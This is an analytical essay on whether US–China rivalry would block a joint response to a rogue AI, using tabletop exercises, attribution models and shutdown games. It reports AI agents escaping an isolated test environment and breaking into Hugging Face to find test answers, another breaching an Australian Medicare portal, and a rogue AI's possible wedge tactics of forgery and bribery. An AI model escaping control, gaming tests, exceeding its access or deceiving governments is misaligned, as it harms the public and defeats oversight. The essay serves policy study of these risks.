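# Would US–China Rivalry Prevent a Joint Response to a Rogue AI?

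## What is the argument that rivalry would divide humanity against a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of its developers and of any government, and that resists being stopped. The United States and China would be the states best placed to fight one, since they own most of the world's advanced AI hardware and employ many of the people who understand it. They are also each other's chief military and economic rivals. Although both would have an interest in stopping the AI, several writers on AI risk expect that the two governments would distrust each other more than they feared it, so the AI would face a divided opponent.

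Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gave an early version of the argument in a 2023 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that distrust could keep the great powers from taking precautions together, and that an AI could then offer the weaker ones technology in return for machines and shelter. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional arms race in which Washington turns down a Chinese offer of a pause and the two countries' AIs later agree to support each other against the humans. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story in which a rogue model uses forged intelligence to start a war between the two countries.

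The interview and the two pieces of fiction are useful for showing how the parts of a catastrophe might fit together, but they give little idea of how likely each part is. Clymer, who works on AI safety, says his story is not a prediction. *AI 2027* does aim to be accurate, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Even so, judging how likely each part is requires looking at how governments actually behave.

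### Loss of control and the joint response

No human directs a rogue AI, whereas humans give the orders when a state launches a cyberweapon or a criminal uses an AI tool. Governments have long experience in deterring, bargaining with or arresting people. From outside, however, a rogue AI's attack may look the same as one directed by humans.

Loss of control is the wider situation in which no person or institution can reliably direct or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ on whose control counts. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such systems, quotes two of them. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of scientists, refers to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think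 tank, asks whether the human operator can still constrain the system or return it to a safe state. An American company might be unable to stop its model while Chinese engineers could still cut off the servers in China running the last copies. Control would then be lost under the Institute's definition, but not under the Report's, so long as Washington and Beijing worked together.

Severity varies as well. Bollinger and colleagues describe a scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. At the low end are deviations, which do harm below the national scale. A plausible example is the Amazon coding agent that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, and caused a 13-hour outage. Nobody needs a foreign government to end an outage of that sort. At the high end is strict loss of control, which is permanent,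 so that no government can help. Cooperation between states can change the outcome only in the band between, which Apollo calls bounded loss of control: the damage is severe, and containment is difficult but still possible. (Some researchers also describe a slow loss of control, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit although no AI is seeking power. The argument about rivalry concerns a confrontation, not this kind of drift.)

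In a joint response, the United States and China would work together to identify, isolate and shut down a rogue AI and deny it resources. They would first have to detect it. Bollinger and colleagues list signs to look for, including unexpected connections to outside servers, copies of a system spreading across cloud infrastructure, and odd patterns in the billing and purchase of computing power. Many of the most useful records belong to private companies, and each government can readily obtain only those of firms under its own law. The next step is attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack and whether anyone ordered it. A government that has reached a conclusion must then warn the other convincingly enough that it acts.

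Engineers then disconnect affected networks, isolate data centres and, where necessary, cut the power. Both governments also have to cut off the AI's access to money and resources by stopping banks, chip sellers, server companies and their own officials from dealing with it. Shulman pointed out to Patel that North Korea's government already steals money around the world by hacking, and that an AI could do the same and use the money to hire people under false pretences.

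### Could one country finish the job alone?

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable computers can run many copies of the model. Shutting down one copy therefore achieves little if another is running elsewhere. Vox noted that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue system could quickly copy itself to every server within its reach.

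Suppose some copies of a rogue AI run in Virginia and others in Guizhou. An American court order has no force in Guizhou, so Washington would have to ask Beijing to act, hack the Chinese machines, or bomb them. Beijing could easily take hacking or bombing as the start of a war. Beijing would face the same problem with the copies in Virginia.

In principle, one state could take more drastic measures alone and at short notice. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global Internet, and the deployment of specialised AI tools. The effects would extend beyond that state's borders, though. The established way to produce such a pulse is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, and a government whose power grid and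 computers failed as a result might respond before learning why it was done. Acting alone in this way would avoid the need for the rival's consent, but at the risk of war with the rival.

The opposing case starts from the fact that the most capable models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Shulman himself told Patel that giant server farms are limited in number and identifiable, and that people could physically destroy them until the AI had robust infrastructure of its own or control of human society. Bollinger and colleagues found that the reasoning of the most capable agents has to pass through a small number of cloud providers. *AI 2027* says in a note that escape from the data centre is possible but not the most likely course, because the drawbacks for the AI, such as eventual discovery, would probably outweigh the benefits. If the AI is running in one country's data centres,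 that country's government can switch them off, and at most it needs its rival not to interfere.

This is a serious objection, and its strength depends on how much computing power a rogue AI needs to remain dangerous. If it needs a giant data centre, one government may well be able to deal with it alone. If a few thousand chips in a rented warehouse are enough, the search will take much longer and much of it will have to happen abroad. The objection will probably also weaken over time. Bollinger and colleagues found that outsiders can see less and less of an AI agent as it moves from the cloud to privately owned machines, and they warn that the period in which detection is feasible may be ending.

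Rivalry can also obstruct a shutdown that needs no foreign help. An AI that stays in its data centre is safe from shutdown only while its owners trust it or hesitate to act on their suspicions. In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the American company have circumstantial evidence against their own model but keep it running, partly because pausing alone could give China the lead.

*AI 2027* projected in 2025 that by mid-2026 China would hold about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, some of it on smuggled or older chips, and that its best company would trail the best American models by about six months. It projected that in August 2027 American companies would hold 70 per cent and China 10 per cent, with about a fifth in other countries. If these projections are roughly right, Washington acting alone could reach most of the hardware, but nearly a third would remain out of reach, and Beijing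 acting alone could reach only about a tenth. A six-month lead is also short enough for the United States to fear losing it.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Stopping a rogue AI requires a joint response by the United States and China.
2. A joint response requires that both governments name the same culprit.
3. It requires that each government bear the cost of shutting systems down.
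4. It requires that neither government make a side deal, that is, a bargain in which a state gives the AI resources or protection in return for help against its rival.
5. It requires that nobody provoke the two governments into fighting each other.
6. Rivalry makes it less likely that the governments will meet each of these four requirements.
7. Rivalry therefore makes it less likely that humanity would face a rogue AI as one side.

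The conclusion is comparative. Nobody has to believe that cooperation is impossible in order to accept it, only that rivalry lowers the odds.

Rivalry does harm in a different way in each case. Governments that have blamed each other for cyberattacks for years will suspect each other first when a new one arrives. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the American President's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that closes its data centres while its rival's keep running loses income and also falls behind that rival. A rogue AI can tempt a state with help against an enemy only if the state has one, and its forged evidence of a coming attack will convince people who already expect it.

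Any one of these failures is enough to prevent a joint response. Two governments may agree that an AI is to blame, yet each may wait for the other to switch off first. A government may know it is dealing with a rogue AI and still prefer the AI's help to its rival's goodwill. Or both governments may want to cooperate, but a naval clash caused by a false order may make that politically impossible within a day.

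Small reductions in the chance of meeting each requirement therefore add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four requirements had a 95 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all four would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If rivalry lowered each chance to 80 per cent, the chance of meeting all four would fall to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Real governments would probably do better than 41 per cent because the requirements are linked. For instance, two governments that have agreed on the culprit are harder to provoke into fighting each other. If the four requirements were either all met or all missed, the chance of meeting them all would stay at 80 per cent.

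For the same reason, disproving one step does not disprove the others. If the hardware objection is correct, the United States can deal with the AI alone, and China no longer has to accept the American diagnosis or shut down its own systems. But China still has to refuse the AI shelter and refrain from attacking an American government that has just turned off its own machines. Even if no government would ever bargain with an AI, the governments could still blame each other for the attack, and each could still wait for the other to act.

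### Existing division and exploited division

Part of this argument does not depend on the AI being cunning. Washington and Beijing keep secrets from each other, compete for chips and plan for a possible war, and would do so even if no AI had ever gone rogue. Shulman told Patel that the major powers obviously share an interest in preventing AI from overthrowing every human government, but may still fail to give one another credible assurances about how they will develop and use AI. A rogue AI would benefit from that failure even if it had no grasp of politics.

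The rest of the argument concerns an AI that deliberately uses a wedge strategy, which means using rewards, threats or deception to keep opponents from combining or to split them once they have. The AI might offer advanced technology to the state that has fallen behind, threaten people with an engineered disease and give the cure only to those who surrender, or forge a document or imitate a commander's voice. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which the empire's local enemies made up the great majority of the attacking forces. Keeping opponents apart usually takes less skill than breaking up an alliance, since the AI need only leave existing suspicions in place.

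These two parts of the argument need different evidence. Historians and diplomats can study how far the two governments distrust each other and how they have acted in past emergencies. Predicting how well an AI could exploit that distrust means forecasting its capabilities, which is much less certain. Shulman makes fairly modest assumptions about this. He assumes the AI would be at least as capable as effective human politicians. When Patel suggested that floods of AI propaganda might destroy a country's morale, Shulman answered that people put up a lot of resistance to persuasion and that none of these tools is a magic weapon.

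The remedies differ too. A reliable hotline between Washington and Beijing helps with existing suspicion because each government can ask the other what is going on. If an AI can imitate the person on the other end, the hotline helps only if both governments can confirm who is speaking.

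## Would Washington and Beijing agree on who the attacker is?

If the two governments begin by suspecting each other, they can respond jointly only if evidence they both accept changes their minds soon enough for a shutdown to work.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested this situation in the Robot Insurgency exercise mentioned earlier, which it ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. RAND lists about 50 participants, made up of seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former US government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Most participants in the first three groups were analysts, while the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials.

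Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security, and a facilitator acted as the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

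All four groups spent part of the first turn arguing about who the attacker was, because their response depended on it. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond forcefully and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

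The players thought the US could not mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time. A government would struggle to send forces to the Taiwan Strait to deter a Chinese attack while asking China to open its networks to joint inspection. Cooperation would also mean telling Beijing which American systems had failed and how, which would be dangerous if Beijing had attacked them.

Fear of a further attack made the choice harder, and players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive measures. The uncertainty is greatest in the first days, when evidence about the culprit is weakest, so a government may well start mobilising before its investigators have much to report.

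The players still worried about China even when dealing with a rogue AI. They asked for ways to deter Beijing and other governments from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy with it. In all four runs, they also said that international cooperation would be vital and that a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help if it was set up beforehand. A government can pursue both deterrence and cooperation, but Beijing would have to believe that the American forces on alert were there only to deter it.

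The players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. RAND calls these no-regret options. They would protect the United States while investigators worked, but would do little about copies of an AI running in China.

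The exercise is limited as evidence about the two governments. It had no Chinese team, so nobody had to work out what Beijing would believe or how it would read American preparations. The organizers also supplied the correct attribution after a week, when a real committee might still be hearing conflicting assessments from its own agencies. The AI never communicated, so it never denied the attack or blamed anyone else. RAND's analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions and do not report how many participants favored each position. The exercise therefore gives good reason to think that Washington's response would depend on attribution, but it cannot show whether Washington and Beijing would reach the same answer.

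### How sure would Washington need to be?

The numbers in this example are invented, only to illustrate the players' dilemma. In this example, either China or a rogue AI carried out the attack, and Washington must either cooperate with Beijing or mobilise against it. The right choice causes no extra harm, and the wrong one causes the harm shown below.

| | China is guilty | A rogue AI is guilty |
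|---|---|---|
| Washington cooperates | 60 | 0 |
| Washington mobilises | 0 | 100 |

Mobilising wrongly costs more here because it gives the AI time to spread and may start a war with a country that has done nothing. Let *p* be the probability that China is guilty. The expected cost of cooperating is 60*p*, and the expected cost of mobilising is 100(1 − *p*). Cooperation is better when

60*p* < 100(1 − *p*), or *p* < 0.625.

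Washington can therefore do better by cooperating even when it thinks China is the more likely attacker. At *p* = 0.6, for example, its expected loss is 36 if it cooperates and 40 if it mobilises.

Suppose Washington begins with a probability of 0.7 that China is guilty. Mobilising then looks better, at 30 against 42. Investigators next find evidence that is three times likelier to appear if a rogue AI is responsible than if China is. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability of Chinese guilt is

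0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 0.4375,

or about 0.44. Cooperation now has an expected cost of about 26 and mobilisation one of about 56. A single piece of moderately strong evidence has reversed the decision.

Years of hostility could reverse this result in two ways. First, they could make Washington more suspicious from the start. If it had initially put the probability of Beijing's guilt at 0.9, the same evidence would have lowered it only to 0.75, and Washington would still mobilise. Second, hostility could make misplaced trust seem more damaging. If officials feared that a guilty Beijing would use the period of cooperation to seize Taiwan, they might rate the harm from cooperating wrongly at 150 instead of 60. The threshold for mobilising would then fall to 0.4, and Washington would mobilise even at a probability of 0.44.

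The no-regret measures give Washington a third choice, which is to wait before either cooperating or mobilising. If waiting leads to a loss of 20 whoever is guilty, it is better than cooperation when *p* is above one third and better than mobilisation when *p* is below 0.8. Between those values, Washington should protect its own systems and keep investigating. But the loss from waiting grows as an AI spreads, and once it exceeds 37.5, waiting is not the best choice at any value of *p*. Fast attribution is therefore very valuable, even if it is imperfect.

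### Evidence the other government cannot check

Washington and Beijing would each have to judge whether the other was behind the attack, probably from different evidence, since each has ready access only to its own companies' records. Bollinger and colleagues concluded that public information alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Some of the best evidence might also come from spying on the other country's networks, and revealing it would give away the source.

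Suppose each government starts with a 0.7 probability that the other is guilty, and both face the costs in the table. Washington then finds its threefold evidence in an American company's logs. Its estimate of Chinese guilt falls to 0.44, and it wants to cooperate. Beijing cannot examine the logs, so its estimate of American guilt stays at 0.7 and it mobilises. If Washington thinks a guilty Beijing is three times as likely to mobilise as an innocent one, its estimate goes back up to 0.7 and it mobilises too. Both governments have reasoned sensibly from what they know, but the delay has given the AI more time.

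Washington would avoid this if it recognised that an innocent but frightened Beijing would mobilise too. The mobilisation would then be weak evidence of guilt, so the estimate would stay near 0.44. Officials would need to be able to picture their own country as a suspect. Exercises with teams playing both governments would be a good way to practise this, but the Robot Insurgency exercise was not set up that way.

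Beijing could simply tell Washington that a rogue AI was responsible. Even if true, the statement would be weak evidence if a guilty Beijing would be almost as likely to make it. If an innocent Beijing would make it 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 30 per cent, an innocent Beijing is three times as likely to make it, which is enough to change Washington's decision to mobilise. If a guilty Beijing would make it 75 per cent of the time, the probability of guilt falls only from 0.7 to about 0.66, and Washington still mobilises.

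### Escapes that the host does not notice

A government can report an escape only if it knows about one. The best-documented case of a developer failing to recognise what its own AI had done is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of released and unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

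Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The following day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and announced this on 21 July.

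The company therefore did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack until nine days after the break-in began. It had earlier opportunities to notice. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity during the same type of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as describing several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

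If the victim had been a Chinese company, its investigators would have found a skilled intrusion and the name of an American company's server. They could have correctly traced the attack to OpenAI and still been wrong to infer that anyone there had ordered it. If Beijing had demanded an explanation on 17 July, the American government might have honestly said that it knew nothing about the attack, and it would have had to retract that statement three days later.

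These agents were not a rogue AI in the full sense used here. They were trying to get good results on tests OpenAI had set, by means it had not intended, and the technical report shows little sign that they had larger aims. A system that was deliberately hiding could be harder to trace, but governments would presumably assign far more people to the investigation if lives had been lost.

The case also gives some grounds for optimism, because the two companies linked their investigations within a day of comparing records. Matching credentials are good evidence because each side found them independently, so neither had to take the other's word. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies with an existing business relationship. To do the same, Chinese and American investigators would have to exchange sensitive details of their networks while each side still suspected the other of the attack.

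### Escapes that the host does not report

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before it told the victim. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), one of its internal models broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, shows that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

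OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address that the agency in charge of Medicare uses for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised the company's delay. He also said that investigators would look into why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

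Australia is an American ally, and its deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. If a low-stakes warning between allies can take this long, ordinary administrative channels are too slow for an AI that is spreading. Part of the delay came from the receiving government, so requiring developers to report would not be enough. Officials also need to know where a warning will arrive and who has to read it.

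Bollinger and colleagues recommend that investigators look for a mismatch between ability and purpose, such as using the skills of a state intelligence service for a trivial end. The experts they interviewed thought this was one of the most useful signs of an AI out of control. Breaking into a government server to answer a question about skin medicines fits that description. But the purpose was recorded in OpenAI's files, so an Australian investigator with only the server's records would have seen a foreign intruder reading internal files, and could easily have taken it for a spy.

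A company can also stay silent deliberately. OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had targeted a German wiki only after Reuters revealed the incident in September 2026. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had applied such pressure, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents like this. The employees' account remains an allegation, but an outside government could not have relied on the company to disclose the incident promptly.

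Governments would have stronger reasons than companies to conceal an escape. The host state might hope to shut the AI down before anyone else noticed. Admitting the escape could expose a secret military project or a weakness in the state's defences, and other countries might demand compensation or access to its laboratories. Most seriously, its rival might treat the news as grounds for hacking or bombing the data centres where the AI was running. The longer the host waited, the worse an eventual admission would look, because it would also have to explain the delay.

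However, concealment becomes riskier when the AI is doing visible damage. If the rival is likely to trace the attack anyway, the host government does better to explain it first. Early disclosure is most attractive to a government that expects detection and believes a prompt report will bring help. A government has little reason to disclose the attack if it expects sanctions or an attack on itself whatever it says.

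### A state behind the AI

Conversely, a state could launch an attack and blame a rogue AI. An espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made public in November 2025 comes close to showing how this could work. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

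Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few important points, such as approving the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. They had got Claude to take part by pretending to be employees of a security firm running legitimate tests. Claude was therefore not pursuing its own goals or resisting anyone who tried to stop it. Yet a victim watching its own network would mostly have seen an AI working faster than any human team could.

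Anthropic could see the people behind the campaign because they were using its service, which recorded their instructions. A state that ran its own model on its own computers would leave no such records with an outside company. Identifying the model would not settle who the attacker is either, since anyone can download and run a model whose weights are public. The speed of an attack is also poor evidence. Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value sign of lost control because it is easy to imitate.

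The campaign also illustrates the problem of evidence that others cannot check. Anthropic's public report did not include the technical indicators, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other investigators normally use to test an attribution. Anthropic may well have been right, and it may have shared more in private. But a Chinese official with only the public report would see an accusation by an American company, based on the company's own records.

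A government that had launched an attack could blame an AI to spread doubt among the victim's allies and delay retaliation until it had achieved its aims. This excuse has become more plausible since 2026, because AI agents have now broken into outside systems without orders. If the government said its own model had escaped, it would be admitting incompetence and inviting demands to inspect the laboratory and shut the model down. Blaming an AI of unknown origin would be less damaging, and blaming one built by the rival's companies would be less damaging still.

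Some attacks could not be clearly attributed to either a state or an AI. A state might send an AI agent to spy on its rival, and the agent might then move on to targets nobody had chosen and ignore orders to stop. The state would be to blame for starting the operation, but it would be telling the truth when it said it had lost control. The Robot Insurgency players asked for a way to tell accidents from intentional attacks, but for a joint response the more urgent question is whether the government now wants the AI stopped. If it does, the two countries could work together while still arguing about who was to blame.

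### A true report that sounds like an excuse

A guilty government might blame an AI, so an innocent government that blames one will struggle to be believed. It would also have to give its account early, when it was most likely to get details wrong. OpenAI's dealings with Australia show that early accounts can be wrong even when a company has admitted responsibility. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But its later public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), said that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and statistics.

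The account may have changed only because the investigation was still going on. Australia could question OpenAI's representatives at a parliamentary hearing, and had no reason to think the company was covering up an American attack. But Chinese officials who received two inconsistent accounts from Washington might conclude that the first had been a cover story, and American officials might conclude the same about inconsistent accounts from Beijing.

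Waiting until the facts are certain would use up the time in which containment is easiest. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Between rival governments, an early warning would work best if it separated what investigators had confirmed from what they suspected, so that a later correction did not look like a lie. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could carry such a warning, though the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe it.

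Independent investigators can help if they see enough. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their work could not settle what the company had missed in May and June. The analysis appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. A review that slow could help to assign blame, but it would come much too late to guide a joint shutdown.

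The most convincing evidence might be damage on both sides. In RAND's scenario the attacks were worldwide, and Beijing would be unlikely to cripple its own power grid just to look innocent. If Washington judged such damage in China to be 20 times likelier under a rogue AI than under a Chinese attack, the probability it assigned to Chinese guilt would fall from 0.7 to about 0.1. Foreign companies and satellites could detect a major blackout without the Chinese government's help. Agreeing on the culprit would then be much easier than it was in the first hours of the exercise.

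If an AI openly attacked both countries, they would have good reason to believe each other. But if it damaged only American systems, or forged evidence of Chinese involvement, Washington would have little to rely on beyond Beijing's word and whatever records Beijing was willing to show.

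## Why might each side hold back even when both know the danger?

Even if Washington and Beijing agree that a rogue AI is behind the attacks, each must still switch off systems that its economy and armed forces depend on, without knowing whether the other will do the same. How much this would hurt them depends largely on decisions both countries made earlier, while competing to build advanced AI.

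### The race before the crisis

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a competition. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

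A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams differ little in ability and the race goes to whoever takes the most risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. For two teams and a μ of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

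| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row because a team that could tolerate its rival's success has less reason to gamble. Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

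Knowing how capable each team is can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. A team that does not know it is losing has less reason to take those risks. Inspections can check whether a rival has kept a promise without revealing how capable it is. For example, an inspector could confirm that a data centre is switched off without revealing how good its models were. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

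The model is deliberately simple. Its teams cannot negotiate with or sabotage each other, and all of them feel the same enmity. It also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Real governments have more options, though some, such as sabotage, are themselves dangerous.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how the same reasoning could lead a government to accept a risk to its own survival. In the example, the United States is close to building a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. A government that cares only about its own survival will go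 ahead, since 10 per cent is less than 20.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect that fear of falling behind could push officials to tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Rivalry can therefore make a loss of control more likely before it affects how governments respond to one.

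### Why shutting down could mean disarming

Shulman told Patel that rival states that distrust each other will hurry to put AI into their industry and armed forces. If they later want to shut it down, they will have to disarm.

Even people who worry about losing control of AI recommend its military use. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command and control increasingly essential to military strength. Their advice may well be sound for a country whose rival is doing the same. But once both countries follow it, an order to switch off AI would also apply to the systems that guide drones, direct supplies and warn of missiles.

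Shutting down AI that is already in use is much harder than pausing research. A country that stops training a new model gives up future progress but can start again if its rival cheats, whereas switching off the AI in its air defences weakens it immediately. Restarting may also be difficult, because its engineers will have to check whether the rogue AI has tampered with the software.

Governments would look for a compromise, such as switching off commercial data centres while keeping military systems they believe are free of the rogue AI. But neither government could easily tell which of the other's systems were free of it. If Beijing kept its missile warning network running for purely defensive reasons, American officials might suspect it of using the crisis to gain an advantage, and they would have the same reasons as Beijing to keep their own network on.

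The losses would probably be unequal too. If American companies have far more AI computing power than China, as *AI 2027* projected, a complete shutdown on both sides would set the United States back more and shrink its lead, and some American officials would suspect Beijing of welcoming it. Beijing might fear that the United States, with more hardware, could also hide more of it.

### The shutdown as a game

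A simple game with invented values helps to show when these fears would prevent a shutdown. Each government either shuts down its advanced AI systems or keeps them running. If both shut down, they contain the rogue AI, and each gets 8. If only one shuts down, it gets 0 because it has weakened itself while its rival has not. The rival gets 6, since it gains an advantage but still has part of the danger to deal with. If neither shuts down, the AI keeps spreading and each gets 2. One government's results are therefore:

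| | Rival shuts down | Rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Government shuts down | 8 | 0 |
| Government keeps running | 6 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival shuts down. Shutting down then has an expected value of 8*q*, and keeping the systems running has an expected value of 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 2. The government does at least as well by shutting down when

8*q* ≥ 4*q* + 2, or *q* ≥ 0.5.

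Each country will shut down its AI systems only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint action but will act only if it expects the other to act too. Either situation can persist, because neither country gains by restarting alone once both have shut down, or by stopping alone while both are running.

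A government may put *q* below 0.5 even when its rival is willing to act. Suppose Washington is 70 per cent sure that Beijing understands the danger, and thinks that, if Beijing does, there is a 60 per cent chance it trusts Washington enough to shut down. Washington puts *q* at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, and keeps its systems running. If Beijing reasons the same way, both countries keep their systems running, although each would gladly have joined the other in a shutdown.

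The result depends heavily on the values. The next table changes some of them while leaving the value of a joint shutdown at 8.

| Situation | Shut down alone | Keep running alone | Both keep running | Shut down if *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 or more |
| Better verification | 0 | 4 | 2 | one third or more |
| Large gain from holding out | 0 | 9 | 2 | never high enough |
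| Disastrous AI, and acting alone helps | 0 | 6 | −4 | anything |
| Disastrous AI, with each government blaming the other's machines | −6 | 6 | −4 | 0.5 or more |
| Disastrous AI that both must shut out | −6 | 0 | −4 | 0.2 or more |

Better verification lowers the gain from holding out because the rival discovers the cheating sooner and switches its systems back on. If the gain is 4 instead of 6, a government will shut down if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Early discovery would also limit the harm to the government that shut down first. If this raised the value of shutting down alone from 0 to 1, a one-in-five chance would be enough.

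If holding out while the other side shuts down is worth 9, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by keeping its systems running, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of the 8 they would get if both shut down. More trust does not help, because a government that is certain its rival will shut down still prefers 9 to 8. Only changing the values would help, for instance by adding a penalty for cheating.

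The difference also affects whether one country can safely go first. With the starting values, if Washington shut down its systems and could prove it, Beijing would do better by following, since it would get 8 instead of the 6 it would get by holding out. Washington could then go first at little risk. If Beijing valued holding out at 9, it would leave its systems running and Washington would get 0. American officials therefore need to know whether Beijing has complied and also what it wants, which inspectors can do much less to establish.

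### When a worse danger helps

People often expect a terrible enough threat to bring enemies together, and the game supports this in one case. If each government gets −4 when both leave their systems running, but a government that shuts down alone still gets 0, each should shut down its own systems even if it doesn't trust its rival to do the same. It gets 8 rather than 6 if the rival shuts down, and 0 rather than −4 if the rival does not.

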